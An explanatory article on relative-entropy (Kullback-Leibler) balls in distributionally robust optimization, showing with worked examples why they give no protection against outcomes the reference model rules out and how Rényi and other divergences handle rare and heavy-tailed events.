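# Why relative-entropy balls cannot guard against outcomes the reference model rules out

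## What is a relative-entropy ball, and what is it meant to guard against?

A relative-entropy ball is the set of probability models within a chosen distance of one reference model. The "distance" is relative entropy, a quantity from information theory that statisticians also call the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Economists, control engineers and operations researchers use these sets when they have a model of what may happen but do not fully believe it. They pick the decision that does best if the truth turns out to be the most damaging model in the set, rather than the one that does best if the reference model is right.

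The ordinary way to decide under uncertainty uses a single probability distribution P over outcomes, called the reference model. The decision maker works out the loss L that each outcome would bring under each available decision, then chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss under P. But P is usually an estimate, and a search through many decisions tends to select one whose expected loss is too low under P, so the chosen decision does worse than predicted. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), lists several names that different research communities have given this problem, including the "optimizer's curse" and overfitting.

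One reaction is to give up on probabilities and use robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973. The decision maker lists the outcomes that could occur and prepares for the worst of them. This treats rare and common outcomes alike, and it can lead to very cautious decisions. Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise that keeps probabilities but uses a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. The decision maker judges each decision by its worst-case expected loss, which is the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

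Early work, starting with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order, defined the set of possible distributions by fixing only their mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets include models that ample data would discredit. Later researchers therefore defined the set as a neighbourhood around a reference model, and a relative-entropy ball is one such neighbourhood.

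Economists reached the same construction from control theory. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe a decision maker who has "only one fully specified model" and surrounds it with other models that would be hard to tell from it with a finite amount of data. They then add an imaginary malevolent second player, who picks whichever of these models hurts the decision maker most. The second player is a way to find out how badly a decision could perform if the original model were somewhat wrong, and using it doesn't require believing that nature is hostile.

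In their online textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish risk (unknown outcomes with known probabilities) from ambiguity (unknown weights on several candidate models) and misspecification (a model whose probabilities are flawed in unknown ways). A relative-entropy ball is best known as a guard against misspecification, though it can also guard against ambiguity. How many of the possible flaws it covers depends on what counts as near to P.

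### Relative entropy

Let Q be an alternative model. When there are finitely many outcomes, with probabilities pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, the relative entropy of Q from P is

KL(Q||P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is the average, weighted by Q's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's for each outcome. An outcome with probability zero under Q contributes nothing. If Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P, the relative entropy is infinite. For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

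Suppose a loss of 10 occurs with probability 0.1 under P, and otherwise there is no loss. An alternative Q doubles that probability to 0.2. Then

KL(Q||P) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444.

An alternative that gives the loss a 50% probability is further away, at 0.51. Swapping the two models changes this to 0.37. The order of the models matters, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense.

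The logarithm of qᵢ/pᵢ is the evidence that one observation supplies for Q over P, so the relative entropy is the average evidence per observation when Q is true. At 0.0444 per observation, ten independent observations would typically favour Q by odds of about 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence. A hundred would favour it by about 85 to 1. When the relative entropy is small, a person with little data could therefore easily mistake one model for the other, which is the kind of mistake that Hansen and Sargent's decision maker fears.

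### The ball and its radius

The relative-entropy ball of radius η around P contains every model Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ η. If η = 0, it contains only P, so the decision maker trusts P completely. In the two-outcome case, a ball with η = 0.0444 contains every model that puts the probability of the loss between roughly 0.024 and 0.2. P and η determine the whole set, so the decision maker does not have to list the models.

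The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability or, for a continuous distribution, the region where its probability lies. A model Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. For example, if P is a fair die, a loaded die that never lands on six is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but a die that sometimes shows a seven is not. A relative-entropy ball around P contains only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to P, because any other model has infinite relative entropy.

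For example, a decision might have three possible outcomes, with losses of 0, 10 and 1,000. The reference model P gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the loss of 1,000 is an excluded outcome.

| Loss | Probability under P | Probability under the worst model in the ball, η = 0.0444 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the decision maker can buy complete insurance for 1.5. Someone who trusts P declines, since the expected loss without insurance is only 1, but someone who guards against the whole ball buys, since the worst-case expected loss is 2. The loss of 1,000 plays no part in this choice. As its designers intended, the ball protects the decision maker against the risk that the reference model understates how often a loss of 10 occurs, even if the true frequency is twice the estimate.

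### A limit or a penalty

There are two ways to restrain the imaginary second player. In the limit form, the player maximises the expected loss E_Q[L] over all models with KL(Q||P) ≤ η. In the penalty form there is no fixed boundary, and the player maximises

E_Q[L] − θ·KL(Q||P),

so that each unit of relative entropy costs θ. A very large θ makes departures from P too expensive to be worth much, and the decision maker behaves almost as if P were certain. A small θ makes them cheap, which calls for more caution. Having no fixed boundary does not let in models that give probability to an excluded outcome, because the penalty on them would be infinite.

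The two forms are closely related. Hansen and colleagues show that θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, the rate at which the worst-case expected loss grows as η increases. They prove that a solution of the limit problem also solves a penalty problem for some θ. Going from a penalty back to a limit requires an extra condition, that the value of the game is the same whether the decision maker or the second player moves first. When that condition holds, the robust decision is also the best decision for someone who simply believes the worst-case model.

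People choose between the two forms partly for convenience. The limit form fits an older theory of choice, the max-min expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a person holds several probability distributions and judges each option by the one least favourable to it. The penalty form is easier to use when decisions unfold over time. Under a limit, the analyst has to track how much relative entropy the second player can still use, which is unnecessary with a constant θ.

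### The dual formula

Finding the worst model in the ball looks laborious, since the search runs over probability distributions. A standard result replaces it with a search over one positive number:

worst-case expected loss = minimum over θ > 0 of { θη + θ ln E_P[exp(L/θ)] }.

The right-hand side uses only P, the losses and the radius. No alternative model appears in it.

In the three-outcome example with η = 0.0444, the best value of θ is about 12.33. Then exp(L/θ) is 1 for the loss of 0 and 2.25 for the loss of 10, and the loss of 1,000 has weight zero in the average under P. That average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125. Its logarithm times θ is 1.45, and adding θη = 0.55 gives 2, as in the table. Other values of θ give larger totals (2.03 at θ = 10, 2.15 at θ = 20), so they give safe but looser bounds.

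The same calculation also gives the worst model. We multiply each probability under P by exp(L/θ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Here 0.9 becomes 0.9/1.125 = 0.8, and 0.1 becomes 0.225/1.125 = 0.2. Statisticians call this exponential tilting, because it shifts probability smoothly towards the outcomes with larger losses. In their 2023 journal article *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent repeat a remark by the engineer James Bucklew that such tilting is a statistical version of Murphy's law.

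Hu and Hong prove in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the formula gives a finite answer only if the loss has a light right tail under P, which roughly means that very large losses become unlikely at least exponentially fast. If the tail is heavier, the worst-case expected loss is infinite however small the radius. The condition always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. For a large enough radius, no positive θ attains the minimum, and the formula approaches its lowest value as θ shrinks to zero.

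### Why the method caught on

Much of the appeal of a relative-entropy ball is that it needs only one reference model, which the analyst usually has already, and one number. Theories with several probability distributions do not specify where those distributions come from, which Hansen and colleagues consider a drawback for applied work.

Hu and Hong also show that the robust problem is often no harder to solve than the original problem with P taken as correct. If the loss is convex in the decision, the robust version stays convex, so standard software can handle it. The problem needs hardly any computation when P is a normal distribution and the loss is linear in the uncertain quantities. The worst-case expected loss is then the ordinary expected loss plus σ√(2η), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss under P. A radius of 0.0444 therefore adds about 0.3 standard deviations. The worst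 model is again normal, with the same variance and a shifted mean. Unsurprisingly, the method spread widely, and Kuhn and colleagues list uses in portfolio selection, signal filtering, hypothesis testing and the analysis of extreme values.

Choosing the radius is difficult. When there are finitely many outcomes, analysts can derive it from data, but Hu and Hong concede that they have no comparable guide for continuous distributions. Economists have tended to rely on the statistical meaning of relative entropy. They ask how far a rival model could be from P before the difference would probably have shown up in the available data, and they set the radius accordingly.

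Machine-learning researchers also use relative entropy to keep an agent's policy π, its distribution over actions, close to a trusted reference policy π0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a penalty on relative entropy as common in training language models on human judgements. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents the version that sets a limit on it, and says that some recent large-scale training uses neither the penalty nor the limit.

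## Why can no model in the ball give probability to an excluded outcome?

The loss of 1,000 dropped out of the earlier example because relative entropy is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, state this rule as a convention for dividing by zero. Choosing a finite value instead would not work, because relative entropy grows without bound as P's probability for the event approaches zero while Q's stays fixed.

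### The proof

Take any event A, such as "the loss exceeds 500". Let p be its probability under P and q its probability under Q. Now merge all the outcomes into two, "A happens" and "A does not happen". Merging throws away detail, so it cannot make the two models easier to tell apart, and relative entropy cannot rise. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for groupings of any kind, including groupings of continuous outcomes. When there are finitely many outcomes, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1, the reason is visible in an exact identity:

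KL(Q||P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q·K₁ + (1 − q)·K₀.

Here K₁ is the relative entropy between the two models within A, after rescaling each so that A has probability one, and K₀ is the same quantity outside A. Relative entropy is never negative, so dropping K₁ and K₀ leaves a lower bound:

KL(Q||P) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If q is positive and fixed, the first term on the right grows without limit as p shrinks to zero, because q/p does. The second term cannot offset this growth, since it never falls below −1/e, or about −0.37, whatever p and q are. The growth is slow, however. With q = 0.01, the first term is about 0.09 when p is one in a million and only about 2.26 when p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A tiny positive p is therefore very different from p = 0, where the relative entropy is infinite for any positive q. So if the relative entropy is finite, q must be 0 whenever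 p = 0. Since A could be any event, every model in the ball is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

A second route to the same result never divides by p. Dupuis and Mao (2019), in *Formulation and properties of a divergence used to compare probability measures*, start from a standard formula in which relative entropy is the least upper bound, over all bounded functions g of the outcome, of

E_Q[g] − ln E_P[exp(g)].

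Suppose A has probability zero under P and probability q > 0 under Q. Let g equal some number c on A and 0 everywhere else. Then E_Q[g] = cq. Under P, g is 0 with probability one, so the logarithm is ln 1 = 0. The relative entropy is therefore at least cq for every c, so it is infinite. Dupuis and Mao call the requirement of absolute continuity the "one important shortcoming" of relative entropy and trace it to the very large class of functions g that the formula allows.

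One occurrence of A would refute P outright. Because that observation is infinitely strong evidence against P, the average evidence is infinite even if A is rare. But someone with limited data may not see A at all. If A has probability 0.01 under the true model, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred independent observations will not include it. A model that gives A positive probability can therefore be hard to tell from P in practice and still lie outside every relative-entropy ball around P. This is awkward for the method, because its designers wanted the ball to include the models that limited data cannot rule out.

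The proof also applies to ordinary events. If P is a normal distribution for tomorrow's price change, every individual value has probability zero, including zero itself. A model that gives a 5% chance of no change is therefore outside the ball at any radius. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) list this among the objections to relative-entropy balls, and ask whether someone with a continuous model of defaults can be sure that the true process is not discrete. They don't consider it a serious obstacle in practice, because an analyst can add distributions whose expectations are close to those already in the ball, which barely changes the measured risk. That reply works for the price example, where a change of exactly zero produces about the same loss as a very small one, but not for a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which adds 10 to the expected loss.

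Combining relative entropy with another measure of distance does not remove the restriction either. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, study how much wind, solar and storage capacity to build, using a reference model with a finite list of scenarios for renewable output and demand. Their distance is a weighted sum of relative entropy and the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is moved between outcomes and how far. The Wasserstein distance can be finite for a model that gives probability to an unlisted outcome, but the relative entropy is infinite, so the sum is infinite for any positive weight on relative entropy. Shen and colleagues prove that every model in their set therefore stays on the listed scenarios, however small that weight and however large the finite radius. They use this result to simplify the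 computation, since they can find the worst model by varying only the probabilities of the listed scenarios.

### Why a larger radius does not help

A decision maker who suspects that P is badly wrong will naturally choose a larger η. In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 1,000 and reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the worst-case expected loss rises as η grows, as follows.

| Radius η | Probability of the loss of 10 in the worst model | Worst-case expected loss |
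|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

The figure stops at 10, the largest loss that P allows. This ceiling is the essential supremum of the loss under P, which is the smallest number M such that losses above M have probability zero under P. By the proof above, those losses also have probability zero under every model in the ball, so no model in the ball can have an expected loss above M.

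To see that the worst case actually gets this far, condition P on its own worst allowed event. In the example, this means assuming that the loss of 10 occurs. The conditional model gives that event probability one and everything else probability zero. For any event A with positive probability under P, conditioning multiplies P's probabilities inside A by 1/P(A), so the log ratio is the same for every outcome that remains, and

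KL(P conditioned on A || P) = −ln P(A).

The loss of 10 has probability 0.1, so the conditional model lies at a distance of −ln 0.1 = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Once the radius reaches that value, the ball contains the model and the worst-case expected loss is exactly 10. Breuer and Csiszár prove the general result in terms of profit, so their worst case is a minimum. They call balls this large "pathological" and say they can arise with bond portfolios, for example, because the possible loss is bounded.

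At η = ln 10, the ball in the example already contains every model that puts all its probability on losses of 0 and 10, so a larger radius adds no models.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11, which is above the robust bound at every radius. This true model differs from P only by moving one percentage point of probability from the loss of 0 to the loss of 1,000. A model that makes the loss of 10 certain moves ninety percentage points, yet it enters the ball at a radius of 2.30. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether the ball covers it, because the error must also stay within the support of P.

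The ceiling itself may have probability zero under P, as a loss of exactly 10 does when losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. In that example, conditioning P on the top 1% of losses gives a model with relative entropy ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and an expected loss of 9.95. Conditioning on a smaller top fraction raises the relative entropy and brings the expected loss closer to 10, so the worst case approaches the ceiling as the ball's radius grows but never reaches it.

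If P allows arbitrarily large losses, the worst-case expected loss has no ceiling as the radius η grows. In the normal case that Hu and Hong solve, it grows with the square root of η. A large enough radius can then give a bound above the true expected loss even when the truth includes an excluded disaster, but only by coincidence. The bound grows because larger balls contain models that give more probability to large losses P already allows, and it would be the same if the excluded disaster were harmless.

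### Losses that never enter the calculation

The dual formula shows this because the losses appear in it only inside an expectation under P. That expectation multiplies the loss of 1,000 by zero, so replacing it with a loss of a million, or with a gain, doesn't change the formula's value.

The penalty form has the same limitation. Its value is θ ln E_P[exp(L/θ)], which again depends on the losses only through an expectation under P. In the example it is 7.70 at θ = 1 and 9.77 at θ = 0.1, and it approaches the same ceiling of 10 as θ shrinks to zero. Even with a penalty close to zero on departures from P, a decision maker has no protection against the loss of 1,000.

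Using several reference models helps only if at least one of them gives the outcome positive probability. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) builds a separate relative-entropy ball around each member of a family of candidate models. The term λ ln E[exp(Z/λ)] appears for each candidate, where Z is the loss and λ plays the role of θ. If every candidate excludes an outcome, the value of exp(Z/λ) at that outcome is multiplied by zero in each expectation.

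Kuhn and colleagues show where a loss on an excluded outcome could have entered. They derive a dual problem for a broad family of divergences, and in general it carries an extra condition:

λ₀ + λc ≥ the largest loss over all listed outcomes, whether or not P allows them.

Here λ₀ and λ are the variables of the dual problem, and c is a constant fixed by the divergence. Roughly, c is how much the divergence increases for each unit of probability that Q places where P has none. For some divergences c is finite, so a large enough loss on an excluded outcome changes the answer. For relative entropy c is infinite, so the condition holds automatically and losses on excluded outcomes have no effect on the answer.

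### Choosing the disastrous action

A bound that is too low can also rank decisions incorrectly, as the following pair of actions shows. The ranking matters more than the size of the bound to the person who has to choose.

Suppose the decision maker can pay 0.5 to cap the loss at 10. The cap is worthless in the two outcomes that P allows but extremely valuable in the excluded one.

| Outcome | Probability under P | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap |
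|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disaster | 0 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

Every model in every ball gives the disaster probability zero, so under each of them the expected loss is exactly 0.5 lower without the cap. The worst-case expected loss without the cap is 2 at η = 0.0444, 4.95 at η = 0.5, and 10 at any radius from ln 10 upward, and the cap adds 0.5 to each. The robust decision maker therefore declines the cap at every η, and also at every θ in the penalty form. Under the true probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the expected loss is 11 without the cap and 1.6 with it.

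Any positive price, even a millionth, gives the same result as 0.5, and at a price of zero the decision maker is indifferent. More generally, if one action has a smaller loss than another in every outcome that P allows, it has a smaller expected loss under every model in the ball. Its worst-case expected loss therefore cannot be higher, whatever the losses are in the outcomes that P excludes.

Extra caution can even make the result worse. For example, suppose a hedge costs 1.5 and cancels the loss of 10, but raises the loss in the disaster to 5,000. Someone who trusts P completely turns it down, because the expected loss is 1 without the hedge and 1.5 with it. Someone who guards against every model in a relative-entropy ball around P buys it at any radius above about 0.012, because the worst-case expected loss without it is then more than 1.5. Under the true probabilities, the hedge raises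 the expected loss from 11 to about 51.5, because it increases the loss in a disaster to which P gives probability zero.

Robust decisions will often be harmless, or even helpful, in the excluded outcomes. For example, keeping large reserves may protect against many things that nobody modelled. But any such protection is a by-product, because the calculation does not favour an action that provides it over an otherwise equally good action that doesn't.

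### Zero probability and outcomes that nobody listed

In the example, the decision maker knows about the disaster, has worked out the loss it would cause and has given it probability zero. People also omit outcomes they have never thought of. Economists call this unawareness, and *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

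Schipper illustrates the difference with a person buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. One contract makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, and another makes the seller responsible. A third also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer owes the seller an additional payment if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between the first two contracts and prefers both to the third, because the additional payment looks certain. A buyer who has missed the relevant clauses and has no notion of the lawsuit is indifferent between all three. No assignment of probabilities can explain this second buyer's indifference, because "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" cannot both have probability zero.

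Schipper gives a general test for whether a person is unaware of an event or merely gives it probability zero. An event is "null" for a person if what happens in that event makes no difference to the person's choices. A person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If the person merely gives the event probability zero, what happens in its negation still affects their choices.

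Relative-entropy balls protect neither buyer. When a buyer gives the lawsuit probability zero, every model in the ball does the same, so taking responsibility for the lawsuit appears to be free at every η. For the unaware buyer, P and Q are defined over outcomes that don't include the lawsuit. Adding it with probability zero would not change any model in the ball or any worst-case expected loss the buyer had already calculated.

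A reviewer checking the model can see a listed outcome with probability zero, along with its loss, and can ask whether the zero is justified and what would follow if it were replaced by a small positive number. An unlisted outcome has no probability or loss to question, so somebody has to think of it before any change to P can help.

An outcome can also be missing because the list is too coarse. An electricity company might list "storm" as one outcome, with a probability of 0.1 and a loss based on ordinary storms. A storm that destroys the whole network also counts as a "storm", so P does not strictly exclude it. A model in a relative-entropy ball can raise the probability of "storm" to one, but the calculation still uses the loss from an ordinary storm. The error is in the loss assigned to "storm", so changing the probabilities of the listed outcomes cannot correct it.

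## How much protection is there against outcomes the reference makes very unlikely?

Distributions in a relative-entropy ball can make a very unlikely outcome much more likely than the reference does, but they cannot give positive probability to an outcome the reference rules out. The inequality that proves this exclusion also shows how much the probability of an unlikely outcome can rise.

### The largest probability the ball allows

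Let p again be the probability of an event A under P, and q its probability under Q. The two sides of that inequality are equal when Q multiplies every probability inside A by q/p and every probability outside A by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The largest q in a ball of radius η is therefore the solution above p of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = η.

This holds while η is below ln(1/p). At larger radii the ball contains P conditioned on A, so q can be 1.

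When p is small, ln(1 − p) is negligible and the equation becomes

q ≈ (η + h(q)) / ln(1/p), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Since h(q) shrinks to zero as q does, q is close to η/ln(1/p) when p is extremely small. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) obtain the same rate for the worst-case probability of very large losses in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. The table compares the exact solution with this approximation, which is always too low.

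| Probability under P | Largest probability in the ball, η = 0.1 | Approximation η/ln(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.75% | 1.45% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.19% | 0.72% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.68% | 0.48% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.045% | 0.043% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case probability q falls continuously to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Making an event a million times rarer under P, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, divides q by only about 5.5. Lowering p from 10⁻⁹ to zero removes the remaining 0.68%, although hardly anyone could tell from experience which of the two values of p was right.

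The ball allows such large increases in probability because relative entropy measures average evidence. Suppose Q gives an event a probability of 0.68% and P gives it one in a billion. One occurrence would favour Q by odds of 6.8 million to 1, but the event is absent from 99.32% of observations, each of which slightly favours P. The average is 0.1, the same as for a model that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.26.

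Raising an outcome's probability from zero to one in a billion can reverse a decision. In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 1,000, suppose that P gives the loss of 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. The expected loss under P rises by only a millionth, but at η = 0.1 the worst-case expected loss rises from 2.6 to about 7.9. Capping the loss at 10 for a price of 0.5 brings it down to 3.1, so the robust decision maker now buys the cap they declined at every radius when the probability was zero. An analyst could produce this change deliberately by adding a small probability.

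If the loss of 1,000 has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it has almost no effect on the worst case. Within the ball, its probability can rise to at most 0.045%, which adds 0.45 to the expected loss. Raising the probability of the loss of 10 increases the expected loss more. But the effect of a tiny probability depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were a million instead of 1,000, the worst-case expected loss would be at least 450.

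### How rare must a failure be?

An engineer may want the probability of a failure to stay below some target under every model in the ball. Hu and Hong calculate how small that probability must be under P for several radii η. For a target of 5%, it must be at most 0.27% when η = 0.1, and at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when η = 1.

Stricter targets soon require unrealistically small reference probabilities. For a target of one in a thousand at η = 0.1, the equation gives a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. No data set could support such a figure directly, so it would have to come from the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. If P gives a failure probability zero, however, every distribution in the ball does too, so the failure meets every target at every radius.

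Hu and Hong also prove that a decision that minimises the probability of failure under P also minimises the worst-case probability, whatever the radius, because the worst-case probability never falls when the probability under P rises. If someone cares only about this probability, using the ball changes the risk they report but gives them no reason to change their decision. If P assigns zero probability to every way in which one design can fail, that design still comes out best.

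### When the worst case is infinite

The slow decline in q causes the opposite problem when losses can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that losses are never negative, and let p(x) be the probability under P of a loss above x. For large x, the ball contains a model that gives such a loss a probability of at least η/ln(1/p(x)). The worst-case expected loss is therefore at least

ηx / ln(1/p(x)).

If losses have an exponential distribution with mean m, then ln(1/p(x)) = x/m and this bound is ηm for every large x. If the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the bound grows without limit as x increases. This is why the worst case is infinite under heavy tails, for which E_P[exp(L/θ)] is infinite at every θ.

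For example, suppose the price is lognormal under P, so that its logarithm is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean price under P is 1.65. A ball with η = 0.1 contains a model that gives a 0.22% probability to prices above 22,000, although P puts that probability below 10⁻²³. The mean price under this model is at least 48. Another model in the ball gives a 0.05% probability to prices above 485 million, which makes the mean at least about 250,000. The mean price has no upper limit across the models in the ball. But a lognormal price is never negative, so every model in the ball gives negative prices zero probability.

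A trader who has promised to deliver the asset, and must buy it at whatever it costs, has an infinite worst-case expected loss. The loss is infinite whether the trader promises one unit or a thousand, so the calculation can't help the trader choose between them. The calculation also shows no risk for a trader who would lose money only if the price became negative. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward used to train a policy cause a similar problem.

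Reducing the radius does not change which kinds of heavy tail a ball allows, as Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove in *What's in a ball?*. This is because an analyst can mix a small share a of an alternative model Q into P. The relative entropy of the mixture is at most a times KL(Q||P), so the mixture fits into any ball once a is small enough. Its tail still shrinks as slowly as Q's, because P's contribution becomes negligible far out.

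Which heavy-tailed models the ball contains depends on the reference model P. Kruse and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a model has finite relative entropy from an exponential distribution if its mean is finite. For a normal reference model, the model's variance must be finite. For a lognormal one, only the average squared logarithm must be finite, which is true of many models with infinite means.

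A ball around a normal distribution contains power laws, under which the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. It therefore covers the common and serious modelling error of assuming that extreme values are much rarer than they are. Based on these results, Kruse and colleagues recommend relative entropy for light-tailed reference models and reject it for heavy-tailed ones.

Some researchers have proposed cutting off the reference model at a very large loss, which makes the worst case finite. Kruse and colleagues object that the cutoff is always somewhat arbitrary. In the lognormal example, the worst-case mean would depend heavily on where the analyst put the cutoff. The cutoff also rules out every larger loss, so the analyst gets a finite answer by giving up all protection against those losses.

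### Bounds based on Rényi divergences

People who study rare events usually need a bound that is accurate relative to the size of the probability. If the reference model puts a failure at one in a billion, a designer learns little from a worst-case probability of 0.68%. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, argue that the standard duality for relative entropy is not useful for such problems.

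The difficulty is clearest in a system with many parts. Suppose that a system fails only if the average across its n independent components is unusual, and that this has probability of about e^(−0.1n) under P. If the true distribution of each component has a relative entropy of 0.01 from the assumed one, the total is 0.01n. As n grows, the worst-case probability of failure over a ball of that radius approaches 0.01/0.1 = 10%, even though the probability under P shrinks exponentially towards zero.

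Atar and colleagues replace relative entropy with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α. For finitely many outcomes and α > 1, it is

D_α(Q||P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ qᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ)^(α−1).

(They also divide by α, which only rescales the radius.) Large ratios of Q to P count for more here than in relative entropy, which is the limit as α falls to 1 if the divergence is finite for some α above 1. When D_α(Q||P) ≤ r, their result gives

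q ≤ (p·e^r)^((α−1)/α).

For Rényi divergence of order 2, the bound is the square root of p·e^r. This divergence also adds across independent components, so if each contributes 0.02, the failure probability in the example is at most e^(−0.04n). This bound does shrink exponentially as the system grows.

The improvement is large for single events too. With order 2 and a radius of 0.1, the exact worst-case probability of a one-in-a-million event is about 0.03%, compared with 1.19% in the relative-entropy ball. For a one-in-a-billion event it is about 0.001%, compared with 0.68%.

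These tighter bounds require a stronger assumption about the tail. According to a formula in Atar and colleagues, the divergence between normal distributions is finite only if the alternative's variance is less than α/(α − 1) times the reference variance, which at order 2 means less than double. At that order, mixing even a one-in-a-million share of a normal distribution with twice the variance into the reference makes the divergence infinite, so the mixture lies outside the ball at every radius. Kruse and colleagues find that closely related balls around a lognormal distribution contain lognormals with slightly heavier tails but no power laws. They consider this too restrictive because limited data are rarely enough to distinguish the two kinds of tail.

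Kruse and colleagues propose a divergence between the two, built to suit the reference model. It admits power laws with a finite moment of an order the analyst chooses, and excludes those with much heavier tails. They apply it to solar particle events, which can endanger spacecraft and their crews. Their reference model is a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, for which relative entropy would give an infinite worst case.

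In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) point out that relative entropy controls only the average of the log ratio of Q's density to P's, whereas bounds on rare events need control over all of its moments. They therefore let the analyst specify the suspected error in the tail directly, by stating how often, under P, the density ratio exceeds each possible value. Their motivating data are 124 failure times of lithium-ion batteries, very few of them in the tails.

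In one of their examples, this frequency falls as a power of the ratio. If the analyst sets the power law's parameter so that the relative entropy is at most 0.1, a model whose ratios follow exactly this pattern can raise a probability from p to at most about p^0.66, for example from one in a billion to roughly one in a million. The assumption is at least explicit, but the analyst has little tail data to guide the choice of pattern.

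A constant cap on the ratio would be simpler, but it would force Q's tail to shrink at least as fast as P's. Birrell and colleagues call this untenable in many cases. For the batteries, they want to test whether very early failures could be more common than the fitted model implies, which a constant cap would prevent.

A Rényi ball of order α > 1 gives no protection against outcomes the reference model P rules out. Setting p = 0 in the bound gives q = 0, and the divergence is infinite unless Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The ball also lies inside the relative-entropy ball of the same radius, because Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises. It therefore protects less against a one-in-a-billion event, which is the only reason it treats such an event more like an impossible one.

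### Robust extreme-value analysis

Engineers and insurers often have to estimate levels beyond anything in their records, such as the rainfall a town should expect once a century. Extreme-value theory supplies a family of distributions for the largest observation in a long period. A shape parameter γ determines the tail, which follows a power law if γ is positive, is roughly exponential if γ is zero, and ends at a finite maximum if γ is negative. The theory holds only approximately for periods of realistic length, so in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) put a Rényi ball around the fitted distribution and calculate the worst-case probability of exceeding each level.

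They prove that for α > 1 the worst-case tail has shape γα/(α − 1), so a power law remains a power law but with a heavier tail. With relative entropy, the worst-case tail around a power law shrinks only logarithmically, which they consider unrealistic. The radius does not affect these shapes.

Blanchet and Murthy apply the method to rainfall on the wettest day of each year over 48 years at a site in south-west England. The fitted model has γ = 0.107 and a once-a-century level of 98.6 mm. They choose α = 2 so that the worst-case shape roughly matches the top of the confidence interval for γ, and they estimate a radius of 0.05 from the data. The worst-case once-a-century level is then about 132 mm, which would occur only about once in 670 years under the fitted model. A relative-entropy ball with the same radius would give about 233 mm, which would occur once in 40,000 years under the fitted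 model. The 132 mm figure depends on assuming that the true shape is at most about twice the fitted one.

A test on simulated data shows why the extra margin can be worth having. Blanchet and Murthy drew 2,000 values from a distribution with a gap between 5 and 55 and tried to estimate the level that one value in a thousand exceeds. For most choices of block size (the number of values from which they took each maximum), the standard 95% confidence interval lay far below the true level. The robust bound was above the true level at every block size tested, although it was very conservative for blocks of fewer than 45 values.

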